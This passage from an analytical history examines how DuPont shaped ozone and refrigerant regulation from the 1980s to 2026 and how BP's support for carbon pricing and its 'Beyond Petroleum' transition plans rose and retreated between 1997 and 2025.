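Falkner explains the producers' success by what he calls technological power, the power to direct innovation and its introduction to the market. Negotiators wanted a treaty date that would not leave hospitals and food shops without refrigeration. Whether a date looked realistic depended on how soon someone would make substitutes in quantity. The companies that could answer this were also deciding how much to invest in substitutes, and governments never seriously considered doing the research themselves. The producers' investment plans therefore largely set the limits of what negotiators thought feasible. Falkner does not claim that the producers dictated the treaty, which was only a second-best result for them.

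DuPont influenced these decisions, but mostly not because governments trusted its judgement. A government could choose 2000 as the phase-out date because there would not be enough of the new refrigerant before then, without thinking DuPont especially wise or honest.

The US government later overrode DuPont's judgement about when to stop making CFCs, even as it became more dependent on the company's factories. DuPont planned to stop in 1994, before the law required it. But American carmakers were only starting to introduce air conditioners that used the substitute HFC-134a that year, and 140 million cars already on the road needed CFCs for servicing. The government feared that voters would blame it for higher repair bills, so it asked DuPont to continue for another year.

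Industry experts also had some real authority through the panel that advised the treaty's members on technology. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) invited them to join as technical specialists, not as company representatives, and governments relied heavily on the panel's findings. In 1995, for example, the panel reported that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically possible but would cost too much, because existing equipment would last longer than that. Governments meeting in Vienna that December settled on 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment.

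*Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (McFarland, 2007), given to a congressional committee, reports that McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, spent two years on loan to UNEP and a year with a support unit of the UN's climate panel. These bodies presumably trusted his competence, but he worked alongside colleagues who could check what he said. Trusting him as an expert did not require anyone to accept DuPont's view of what the law should be.

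When the producers disagreed, governments did not all defer to the same one. Hoechst said it could stop by 1995, while DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. The European Community asked for a date close to Hoechst's, and the United States asked for one that suited DuPont. Falkner attributes the difference largely to the companies' interests. It looks as though each side listened to its domestic producers, as one would expect from lobbying and national interest. But Germany also had a strong environmental movement pressing for an early date, which complicates the comparison.

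### Congress taxes CFCs and limits HCFCs

Congress was less accommodating to DuPont than the negotiators were. By 1989 a congressional subcommittee had asked Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, whether the EPA had the power to capture the windfall profits that producers could expect from a CFC shortage (GAO testimony, 1989). From 1990 Congress took part of these profits through a tax on CFCs that rose over time. The tax went against DuPont's financial interest, but McFarland later acknowledged that it had been useful, because a high price gave equipment owners a reason to repair leaks and recycle the gas.

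DuPont also lost the argument in Congress over HCFCs. It hoped to use them to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs. In January 1990 its representative, Dwight Bedsole, advised legislators to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon do every job. The company said that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs and keep customers using CFCs, which were much worse.

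DuPont's argument had some merit. Its favourite example, HCFC-123, had less than 2 per cent of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12, so one more year of CFC-12 would do as much damage as fifty years of HCFC-123 at the same annual tonnage. But the argument was weaker for HCFC-22, which is more harmful and was the one customers were buying. It also assumed that customers could choose only between CFCs and HCFCs.

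Congress passed limits anyway in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The amendments ended CFC production in 2000 and HCFC production by 2030, ACHR News reported, and were much stricter than the voluntary dates governments had accepted in London four months earlier. By 1991 DuPont had conceded that the most damaging HCFCs needed regulation, though it still defended HCFC-123. DuPont got more of what it wanted abroad. In Copenhagen in 1992, the treaty's members agreed to phase out HCFCs, but the American delegation won permission for large buildings to use them in air conditioning until 2030. Falkner calls the outcome largely friendly to industry and credits DuPont and the French producer Elf Atochem with securing it.

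### Customers who found other solutions

Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Chemical companies had warned that CFC-113 would be harder to replace than other CFCs, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. Yet in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a solvent made from a natural product. Doyle (1991), in *DuPont's Disgraceful Deeds*, a profile based on a Friends of the Earth report, says the source was orange rinds. He adds that IBM was using warm soapy water and that Apple and Northern Telecom had found ways to make boards that did not need cleaning.

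World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. One environmental manager in the industry told Maxwell and Briscoe that his company could see the ban coming and preferred "moving at our own pace" to waiting for DuPont. Similarly, European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons such as butane instead of the HCFC-22 that producers offered them. Hydrocarbons cost more to install but less to buy.

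These companies weakened the producers' influence over the negotiations. At the London meeting the chemical industry opposed controls on methyl chloroform, another solvent. By then the treaty's technology panel had concluded that industry could eliminate at least 90 per cent of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000, and governments added methyl chloroform to the list. This fits Falkner's theory rather well, because the power to define what was feasible had passed to companies with a working alternative. It also suggests that governments had relied on the chemical producers mainly because they had no one else to ask.

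Refrigeration manufacturers, by contrast, had worked closely with the chemical companies for decades and waited for them to supply a new fluid. Greenpeace tried to break this relationship in 1992 by persuading DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten trial refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which it promoted as Greenfreeze. The large German manufacturers first campaigned against the design and then copied it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of the German household market. They were little used in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept them out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. Large commercial systems, the biggest part of the market, also stayed with HCFCs and HFCs.

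Environmental groups objected to HCFCs and HFCs on principle. In *Du Pont*, Greenpeace accuses the company of planning all along to control the market for replacements, and calls both obsolete technologies that should be phased out like CFCs. It also points to a full-page advertisement of April 1992 in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in "US and other developed countries". Some of the criticism was careless. Doyle, for instance, wrongly wrote that HFCs damage the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and the critics were ahead of the regulators on that point.

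### The 1996 deadline

Soon after the pledge, DuPont began to resist proposals for a faster phase-out. In 1989, according to Doyle, it opposed a Senate measure to speed up the timetable and sent its Freon customers a "Call to Action" against such legislation. In January 1990 it testified that moving the deadline to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009) later included this forecast in a collection of similar ones.

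In October 1991, 21 months after that testimony, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs by 1996 and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, by 1994. The company cited a new finding by two UN agencies that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*. DuPont executives also pressed the EPA to bring forward the legal deadline. Early in 1992 Bush moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995, and that November the other members of the treaty agreed to a similar date, as AIP notes.

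Both the science and the market had changed between the two statements. In January 1991 General Motors committed to using HFC-134a in the air conditioners of its 1994 cars. During 1991 the treaty's advisers reported that the world could eliminate almost all CFC use between 1995 and 1997. An early deadline had threatened DuPont in 1990, but it would now push customers to switch sooner to a product DuPont was ready to sell.

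According to the committee's fact sheet, industry quickly developed alternatives and none of the severe dislocation came about. The committee was collecting examples of exaggeration, so it naturally chose forecasts that had turned out badly wrong, and the carmakers' trouble with supplies shows that the concern had some basis. DuPont may also have been wrong in good faith, but its errors tended to favour waiting. In the early 1980s it had underestimated the growth of CFC use, and in 1990 it overestimated the harm from a quick phase-out. A legislator who had followed the subject for ten years had good reason to discount DuPont's timetables while still trusting its chemistry.

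### HFCs and the next round of rules

By 2007 DuPont was asking for stricter rules again. McFarland told Congress that year that the world should phase out HCFCs faster, especially in developing countries, where the treaty set no limits until 2015 and then froze use until an abrupt end in 2040. He said alternatives now existed for almost every use. He also proposed capping the HFCs that warm the climate most, or including them in a wider system of tradable emission permits. Governments agreed to a faster HCFC schedule that September.

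This was the opposite of DuPont's advice on HCFCs in 1990. Since then it had developed HFCs to sell in their place, and in February 2006 it had announced replacements for the HFC-134a used in cars that had about 3 per cent of its warming effect. The European Union had already decided to remove HFC-134a from new car models, starting in 2011. DuPont tended to support limits on one generation of chemicals once it had the next in prospect and a government had begun to act. A sincere company might do the same, since it makes little sense to call for the end of a refrigerant that has no replacement. But governments that waited for DuPont's approval would usually have acted late.

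In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well. The WMO, the UN's weather and climate agency, counted 164 ratifications of this Kigali Amendment by September 2025. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. DuPont had left the refrigerant business before the Kigali meeting, having moved it into a separate company, Chemours, in 2015.

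American manufacturers wanted a national law to match. At a House hearing in January 2020, a supporter of the bill said it would give manufacturers certainty and help them against Chinese competition (U.S. Congress, 2020). The bill would reduce HFC production and consumption to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2036, and was modelled on the part of the 1990 Clean Air Act that dealt with ozone. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, objected in *Questions for the Record* that the bill would shift the market to costlier refrigerants and equipment. The CFC rules had had much the same effect. Congress passed the bill in December 2020 as the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act.

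The law's phase-down of HFC supplies still stands. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA carries it out (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). But the EPA has weakened one of the main rules made under the law. In May 2026 it gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six years beyond the Biden administration's 2026 and 2027 deadlines to stop buying new equipment that uses the most harmful HFCs.

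The EPA estimated that the delay would save $976 million by 2050. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) explains that the calculation fully counted only the lower purchase price of older equipment and left out the losses of manufacturers that had already prepared for the change. HillPhoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration systems for supermarkets, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original dates. It warned the EPA that a delay would prolong demand for the old refrigerants and so raise prices, presumably because the law continues to shrink their supply.

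John Hurst directs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, formerly the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which DuPont helped to set up in 1980 to resist the EPA. He complained that the agency was "rewarding the companies that did not invest". Trade groups sued the EPA in June, and *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court* (Slone, 2026) quotes one of them, a distributors' association, calling the change "legally flawed, economically reckless". California sued in July, when manufacturers and environmental groups had already sued, according to *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (Chemnick, 2026). But *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reported in November that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice President JD Vance visited in 2025, is suing because it thinks the EPA did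 not relax the rules enough.

The companies' support for regulation has therefore survived a change of government, unlike many corporate commitments. They also have money at stake. Companies that build new factories because of a rule will lose money if a later government repeals it, so they will defend the rule whether or not they ever cared about the climate. But the EPA did not defer to these companies in May 2026, although they know the equipment better than its officials do.

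### Ozone recovery and PFOA

The treaty has largely worked. Every country has ratified it, and the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The WMO and UNEP's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments keep their present policies. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) states that the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

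The size of the ozone hole still varies from year to year with the weather. In 2026, an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole, made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) adds that the hole would have been larger without the treaty, and that government scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

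The US government was still honouring DuPont for its part in this in 2002, when it awarded the company the National Medal of Technology for "CFC Policy and Technology Leadership". But the award covered only DuPont's work on ozone, and officials had never treated that work as a guarantee of its conduct elsewhere. In December 1988, nine months after the CFC pledge, the Justice Department sued DuPont for $9.2 million over illegal amounts of lead in petrol. Doyle calculated from EPA figures that DuPont and its subsidiaries released about 348 million pounds of pollution in 1989, more than any other American company.

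The worst case was PFOA, a long-lasting chemical that DuPont used for decades to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It contaminated the drinking water of nearby communities. In 2004, two years after the medal, the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about the risks of PFOA for about 20 years. The charge rested partly on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont had helped Congress draft. The company settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 lawsuits by people who said the chemical had made them ill.

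DuPont's record on ozone did not predict how it would handle a hazard that only it knew much about. Independent scientists could measure atmospheric chlorine and ozone loss, so they eventually found out when the company was wrong about CFCs. But DuPont held much of the evidence on PFOA, and regulators learned of it late. The Montreal Protocol has outlasted DuPont's place in the refrigerant business because it did not depend on trust in the company. Its members have their own scientific and technical panels, which can tell them when to change the phase-out dates.

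## BP, 1997–2026: from "Beyond Petroleum" back to oil and gas

BP, the British oil company, has publicly favoured a price on carbon dioxide emissions since the late 1990s. It has also said publicly twice, around 2000 and in 2020, that it was moving beyond oil, and both times it later returned its focus to oil and gas. DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell once governments restricted CFCs, but BP has never found a replacement for oil and gas that earned it as much. A strong climate law therefore threatened BP's main business more than the Montreal Protocol threatened DuPont's.

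### Browne's speech at Stanford

On 19 May 1997 John Browne, BP's chief executive, spoke at Stanford University, seven months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases. The oil industry had long held that scientists had not proved a link between its products and global warming. Browne (1997), in *Climate Change Speech*, accepted that there was "an effective consensus" among leading scientists about "a discernible human influence on the climate". He added that large uncertainties remained about cause and effect, and even more about the consequences. But he thought governments should consider policy once the possibility of a link "cannot be discounted", without waiting for proof, and he said BP had reached that point. DuPont had reasoned in much the same way about CFCs in 1986.

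Browne then said BP would control its own emissions, pay for more research, join projects such as forest conservation in Bolivia, develop alternative energy and take part in the policy debate. All of this was voluntary. He did not ask for a tax, a cap or any other binding rule, and he called drastic and sudden restrictions on carbon "surely wrong". He came closest to a request when he said that, once governments had agreed on objectives, market-based solutions would probably work better than "regulation alone".

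It was also narrower than its reputation suggests. By Browne's figures, BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, while the total including the fuel it sold was about 95 million, so the promise to control BP's own emissions covered less than a tenth of the total. He hoped to build a solar business with $1 billion of sales within a decade, but said of alternative energy, "That is not instead of oil and gas. It is additional."

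The speech still drew criticism of Browne from within his industry. "He's out of the church," an anonymous industry figure told the Los Angeles Times (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*). Browne (2013), in *A fractured future*, recalled other chief executives asking whether he had lost the plot, while some campaigners accused BP of greenwash. At about the time of the speech, BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, the main American business lobby against limits on greenhouse gases. Shell followed in 1998. Leaving a lobby is better evidence of a change of mind than a speech, because the company gives up a way of fighting the next law. But BP remained a member of the American Petroleum Institute, which also opposed the Kyoto treaty.

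### A market inside the company

In September 1998 Browne pledged to cut BP's own emissions to 10 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, said in *EDF Praises BP'S Commitment To Cutting Greenhouse Pollutants* that this was double the cut industrialised countries had agreed to in Kyoto. The group was not neutral, since it had helped BP design the method.

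BP used an internal version of cap and trade. Managers set a limit for the whole company and divided it into permits, each allowing a business unit to emit one tonne. A unit that could cut emissions cheaply could transfer its spare permits to one that could not. Suppose two units must each cut 100 tonnes, which costs $5 a tonne at the first and $40 a tonne at the second. Acting separately, they would spend $4,500. If the first unit made all 200 tonnes of cuts and transferred 100 permits to the second, the company would spend $1,000.

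BP began with a pilot and opened the scheme to the whole company in January 2000. Its units traded more than 1.5 million tons in the first year, according to Morgheim, a BP employee, in *BP's Emissions Trading System*. A timeline in the EPA's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016) puts BP's emissions at 90 million tonnes in 1990, 95 million in 1998 and 81 million in 2001. BP therefore met its target about nine years early.

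It is less clear that the trading caused the cuts. Victor and House (2006) interviewed BP's managers and traders for *BP's emissions trading system* and found that units did not pay each other for permits. Pressure from senior managers may therefore have mattered more than the permit price. The cuts were also not a costly signal. Browne later said that they had added about $650 million to the company's value, because most of them came from stopping leaks and waste.

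BP still gained some standing from the scheme. Governments and other companies considering emissions trading often pointed to BP as a guide, according to Stanford's summary of *BP's emissions trading system*. But if Victor and House are right, those governments and companies drew a stronger lesson about markets than BP's experience supported.

BP wound down its emissions trading after meeting the target, as Environmental Finance reported, and promised to hold emissions at their 2001 level until 2010. It retired the new target in 2008, according to the EPA's timeline.

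### "Beyond Petroleum"

In 2000, after merging with Amoco and buying ARCO, both American oil companies, BP adopted a green and yellow sunburst as its logo and "Beyond Petroleum" as its slogan. Browne later said he hadn't meant the slogan literally. That is consistent with his Stanford speech, in which he forecast that growing demand for oil would be very profitable. But few people who saw the advertisements had read the speech, and the slogan plainly meant that BP was leaving oil behind.

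BP still spent far more on oil and gas than on alternative energy. In 1999 it paid $45 million to take full control of a solar company, Solarex. The ARCO purchase cost about $27 billion, roughly 600 times as much. In 2005 BP promised to invest $8 billion in alternative energy over ten years, or $800 million a year. That was a large sum for wind and solar power at the time, but only about 6 per cent of BP's total capital spending of roughly $14 billion a year. BP closed its solar business in 2011.

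### Texas City, Prudhoe Bay and Deepwater Horizon

In the Stanford speech Browne had also said that BP's overall goal was "to do no harm or damage to the natural environment". He explained its approach to emissions with the business maxim "what gets measured gets managed".

On 23 March 2005 workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its plants were safe. That rate counted slips and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

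In March 2006 more than 200,000 gallons of oil leaked from a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. BP had last sent a device through the line to check for corrosion in 1998. That August the company found more corrosion and had to shut part of the field.

Four years later, on 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The accident eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to manslaughter and to obstructing Congress by misleading legislators about how fast the oil was escaping. It had given an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put the rate at more than ten times that.

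BP's guilty plea for misleading Congress damaged its authority more directly than the spill did. A careless company can still give honest advice about a carbon tax, but BP had misled legislators on a technical question that it was better placed than anyone to answer. In November 2012 the EPA barred BP from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity". It lifted the ban in March 2014.

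### The US Climate Action Partnership

BP made its first important call for regulation in the United States in 2007, when it helped to launch the US Climate Action Partnership. This alliance of large companies and environmental groups asked Congress for mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases through cap and trade. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey based the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 on the alliance's blueprint, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010).

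BP left the alliance in February 2010, while the Senate was still deciding what to do. Its spokesman, Ronnie Chappell, said the blueprint was finished and the bills in Congress did not follow it, because too much of the cost fell on transport and consumers (Convenience Store News, *ConocoPhillips, BP Quit Climate Coalition*). The House bill would have given refiners only 2 per cent of the free permits, enough for about half of the emissions from refining itself (Power Magazine, *Three Firms Quit USCAP*). Chappell also complained that concessions to coal would keep demand for natural gas, which BP sold in large quantities, flat or falling for 10 to 15 years (AFP, *Companies leave US climate coalition*, 2010).

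These were complaints about who would pay. Under cap and trade, the cap determines total emissions, and the free permits mostly determine which companies bear the cost. BP was entitled to argue about its share, and the bill treated electricity companies much more generously. But BP withdrew from the coalition when a law was within reach, while Shell, which also had refineries, stayed. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, ConocoPhillips drop out of Climate Action Program* (2010) gives BP's explanation that it could be more effective alone. The bill died in the Senate that summer, though it had many other opponents and might well have failed even with BP's support.

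### The 2015 letter and what a carbon price would do for BP

In mid-2015 the heads of six European oil and gas companies (BP, Shell, Total, Statoil, Eni and BG Group) wrote to the officials preparing the Paris climate conference. They asked governments to introduce carbon prices where none existed and eventually connect the national systems. No large American oil company signed. The letter named no price or date, so it committed the companies to little.

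A carbon price could also suit a company that sells gas. A coal power station emits roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and a modern gas station about 0.4 tonnes. A price of $40 a tonne would add $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only $16 to one from gas, giving gas a $24 advantage. The same price would add about 36 cents to a gallon of petrol, which drivers would dislike but mostly pay. This is a case of raising rivals' costs, although replacing coal with gas does reduce emissions as long as not too much gas leaks before it reaches the power station.

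BP also wanted concessions in exchange for a carbon tax. It was a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed an American tax starting at $40 a tonne. Under the plan, the federal government would phase out other carbon regulations, and fossil fuel companies would gain protection from lawsuits over climate damage, as The Intercept's *BP Claims to Support Taxing Carbon, but It’s Spending $13 Million* (2018) described.

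### Washington State: the bill and the ballot

BP faced its clearest test in Washington State, where it owns the largest refinery, at Cherry Point. Inside Climate News obtained hundreds of emails between the company and the office of Governor Jay Inslee, who wanted to pass the country's first carbon tax in early 2018. BP's lobbyist, Denny Eliason, had approached the governor's staff and described BP as one of the more progressive companies on the subject. At the end of 2017, BP sent them 14 points on how to spread the burden of a tax and keep costs down.

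Legislators at least partly conceded most of these points. They cut the proposed tax nearly in half and capped it at $30 a tonne. They also exempted the fuel that refineries burn in their own operations, suspended an existing state limit on large polluters and barred local governments from adding their own carbon taxes. Two disagreements remained. BP wanted to reduce its tax bill by paying for carbon savings elsewhere, such as in forests, and to stop cities and counties from passing other climate policies, including renewable energy requirements. Two hours before a crucial hearing, Eliason told the governor's office that BP would take no position.

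The bill fell a vote or two short. BP's silence hurt it, but the senator who did the most to stop it was a Democrat who wanted the revenue spent on roads. BP said that it had negotiated in earnest and that the legislative session was too short to reach an agreement.

Environmental groups then put their own proposal on the November ballot. Initiative 1631 would have charged $15 a tonne from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation, and spent the money on clean energy, forests and communities. BP gave $13 million to the campaign against it, more than double the previous record for one company on a Washington ballot measure. The oil industry as a whole spent $31.2 million. An October poll had shown 57 per cent of likely voters in favour, but the initiative was defeated, with 57 per cent voting against it. The spending probably contributed to the defeat, though voters had also rejected a carbon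 tax in 2016, when the industry spent only $260,000 against it.

Robert Allendorfer, manager of the Cherry Point refinery, set out BP's objections in a letter to legislators. He argued, E&E News' *Wash. girds for ballot brawl over carbon fee* reported, that the measure exempted six of the state's ten largest stationary emitters, including a coal plant and an aluminium smelter. He also objected that it would not override other state and local carbon rules and would make a successful carbon price harder to achieve later.

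The complaint about exemptions was partly valid, because a fee that leaves out large emitters does less for the climate and shifts the burden to the others. It was weaker for the coal plant, which was due to close in 2025 anyway. BP also had a direct financial interest. Cherry Point would have paid about $36 million in fees in 2020 and probably more than twice that by 2030, according to *4 oil refiners spend big to stop Initiative 1631* (Bernton, 2018). BP's $13 million was therefore less than five months of fees at the 2020 rate.

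BP could have stayed neutral, as Shell did. Shell owned the state's second-largest refinery and also thought the measure badly designed. Its chief executive, Ben van Beurden, declined to support it but said "we are not going to fight it, either" (The Chronicle's *Shell, BP go separate ways as Washington voters weigh new fee*).

### Washington State: the law BP did support

During the ballot campaign, an internal BP note of 14 September 2018, *Blueprint for Carbon Pricing Policy Design*, admitted that some outsiders thought BP supported carbon pricing "in principle only". It attributed this to BP's habit of staying silent on poorly designed proposals, or opposing them, without offering an alternative. It recommended that BP propose its own designs in future, with a price that started low and rose slowly, and with fewer other regulations once the price was in place.

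Five days after voters rejected the initiative, Eliason sent BP's draft of a cap-and-trade law to Reuven Carlyle, the chair of the state Senate's environment committee. In January 2020 the company was running advertisements for such a law, breaking with an industry that preferred to wait for a national scheme (Osborne, *BP bucks oil industry on carbon pricing*, 2020). A month later it announced it was leaving three trade groups, including the Western States Petroleum Association, which had opposed a cap-and-trade bill in Washington (Anchorage Daily News, *BP to pull out of trade groups over climate policies*, 2020).

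The legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act in 2021. BP had testified for it several times and commented on the text, according to BP's own list of its efforts. Carlyle told The New Republic that he already had a working draft and that BP's edits were not dramatic. Joe Fitzgibbon, who sponsored the House version, said BP's support gave cover to moderate Democrats who might otherwise have voted no. Even if those legislators didn't trust BP's judgement about climate policy, they could reasonably infer that a law the biggest refiner accepted would not ruin the industry.

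The law treated refineries far better than the ballot measure would have done:

| Proposal | Price per tonne | Charge on refineries' own emissions | BP's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inslee's bill, early 2018 | Capped at $30 | None on fuel they burned themselves | No position |
| Initiative 1631, November 2018 | $15, rising to about $55 by 2035 | Full fee | Spent $13 million against it |
| Climate Commitment Act, 2021 | Set by auction, $49 at first | Free permits for four years, then for 97 per cent | Helped to draft and defend it |

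BP spent heavily to oppose a $15 fee and supported a system whose first auction set a price of $49, though nobody could have known that price in advance. Grist explains that the free permits protect industries that might otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Bernton's figures imply that Cherry Point emitted about 2.4 million tonnes a year, so its free permits would have been worth roughly $118 million a year at the first auction's price. In 2018 BP had objected to a measure that favoured other trade-exposed industries, but it accepted such favourable treatment when refineries received it too. The refinery's costs do not fully explain BP's position, though, because Inslee's bill had also spared the refinery's own fuel use and BP still withheld its support.

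BP had other reasons to like the law. Companies that supply petrol and diesel get no free permits, but they can pass much of the cost on to drivers. After the law passed, BP spent about $270 million making its Cherry Point refinery more efficient. It expected the work to cut the refinery's emissions by 7 per cent and leave it with permits to keep or sell. BP's government relations manager said "we were doing this anyway". Four months before the vote, BP had bought a majority stake in Finite Carbon, a company that sells credits for carbon stored in forests. Polluters could use these credits to meet part of their obligations. BP denied that the purchase had influenced its position.

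Even so, BP stood by the law in 2024, when a hedge fund manager financed a ballot initiative to repeal it. The company gave more than $2 million to the campaign to keep it, according to ABC News' *Washington state's landmark climate law hangs in the balance in November*. About 62 per cent of voters opposed repeal in the early count, BNN Bloomberg's *Washington State votes to keep carbon tax that was up for repeal* (2024) reported. Experts interviewed for Mulkern's *Why BP and Amazon want to save Washington state’s carbon market* (2024) said that companies prefer a carbon market to more direct regulation, the likely alternative.

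BP has continued to argue over the terms. It warned Washington's regulators that Cherry Point might have to cut output or close if it became uncompetitive, so the allocation of free permits was crucial. In its *Cap-and-Invest Draft Washington-California-Québec Linkage Agreement*, BP also welcomed a plan to link the state's market with those of California and Québec, which would probably make permits cheaper.

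In a 2024 report, Democratic staff of the Senate Budget Committee accused oil companies of privately lobbying against climate measures they claimed in public to support. BP's conduct in Washington State only partly fits that description. The company opposed the 2018 fee openly and gave reasons, some of which were consistent with what it had said in 2010, and it later backed a binding law both before and after the vote. But it would support a carbon price only on terms that were easy on refineries, and the state did not get one for another three years.

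### The 2020 plan

Bernard Looney became BP's chief executive in February 2020. That August, with oil at about $45 a barrel, he announced that BP would cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. It would also stop exploring in new countries and raise its low-carbon investment to $5 billion a year. No other large oil company had promised a production cut of that size. BP halved its dividend at the same time, mainly because the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for fuel.

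Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies wrote, promised and did between 2009 and 2020. They counted how often 39 climate and clean energy terms appeared in the annual reports, adjusting for length. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosure and 11 for action. A company received 1 point for a step that supported the transition, –1 for one that contradicted it and 0 where they found no evidence. Finally, they examined spending, earnings, production and reserves.

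BP had the strongest language and pledges of the four companies, but its actions lagged well behind. Its use of terms in the "transition" category rose from 50 mentions in 2009 to 418 in 2020, its pledges scored far above the others', and it alone had a step-by-step strategy for moving away from fossil fuels. Yet in 2019, when its annual report promised to shift investment away from oil and gas, it added 58,000 square kilometres of new exploration acreage. Between 2010 and the third quarter of 2018 it spent just over 2 per cent of its capital budget on clean energy. This was the highest share of the four, but by 2019 BP had only about 2,000 megawatts of renewable capacity, equal to two large gas-fired power stations.

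Li and colleagues concluded that accusations of greenwashing appeared well-founded. Their spending data came partly from third parties because none of the companies reported this spending consistently. Their word counts also couldn't show why a company used particular words. The study ended only months after Looney announced his plan, too early to judge whether BP would carry it out.

### How the plan shrank

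In February 2023, after a record profit of about $28 billion for 2022, Looney reduced the planned cut in production to 25 per cent. He resigned that September after admitting he had not been fully open with the board about past relationships with colleagues. In February 2025 his successor, Murray Auchincloss, abandoned the plan, saying that BP had gone "too far, too fast" and that its optimism about a fast transition had been misplaced.

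| Date | Target for oil and gas output in 2030 (barrels of oil equivalent a day) | Low-carbon or transition spending |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 million, down 40 per cent from 2019 | $5 billion a year by 2030 |
| February 2023 | About 2 million, down 25 per cent | An extra $1 billion a year, matched by an extra $1 billion for oil and gas |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million | $1.5 to $2 billion a year |

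BP changed its spending categories between these announcements, so the last column is only a rough comparison. BP produced about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2024, so under its latest target it plans no reduction in output. It also raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year.

### Did investors, prices and weak policy force the retreat?

BP's defenders argue that the plan had become unprofitable. Oil averaged about $100 a barrel in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and governments that had been urging companies to produce less now wanted secure supplies. At the same time, higher interest rates and equipment costs hurt renewable energy. In 2023 BP wrote off $540 million on US offshore wind projects. Its shares did worse than those of Shell and ExxonMobil, and the activist hedge fund Elliott Management had bought a stake by February 2025. Li and colleagues, who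 are critical of oil companies, agree that large renewable investments generally earn these companies less than their traditional business and expose them to specialist competitors.

Much of this is true, but the timing weakens the part about investors. BP first scaled back the plan two years before Elliott appeared, when it had more money than ever. Investors could see that oil was earning more, and BP's managers agreed to pursue it, but investors did not prevent BP from paying for the transition in 2023. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, faced similar prices and still invested nearly $5 billion in low-carbon energy in 2024. But it had never promised to reduce its oil and gas production, which suggests that low-carbon investment was easier to sustain than a production cut.

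Prices explain the retreat better, but they also make the original promise less meaningful. In June 2020 BP lowered its long-term forecast of the oil price to $55 a barrel, and that year it suggested that world demand might already have peaked. A company that expects oil to be cheap and demand to fall gives up little by planning to produce less. Li and colleagues even thought BP had a financial reason to reduce its dependence on oil and gas, because production's share of earnings had fallen while its share of spending had risen. Once prices recovered, keeping the promise became expensive and BP dropped it.

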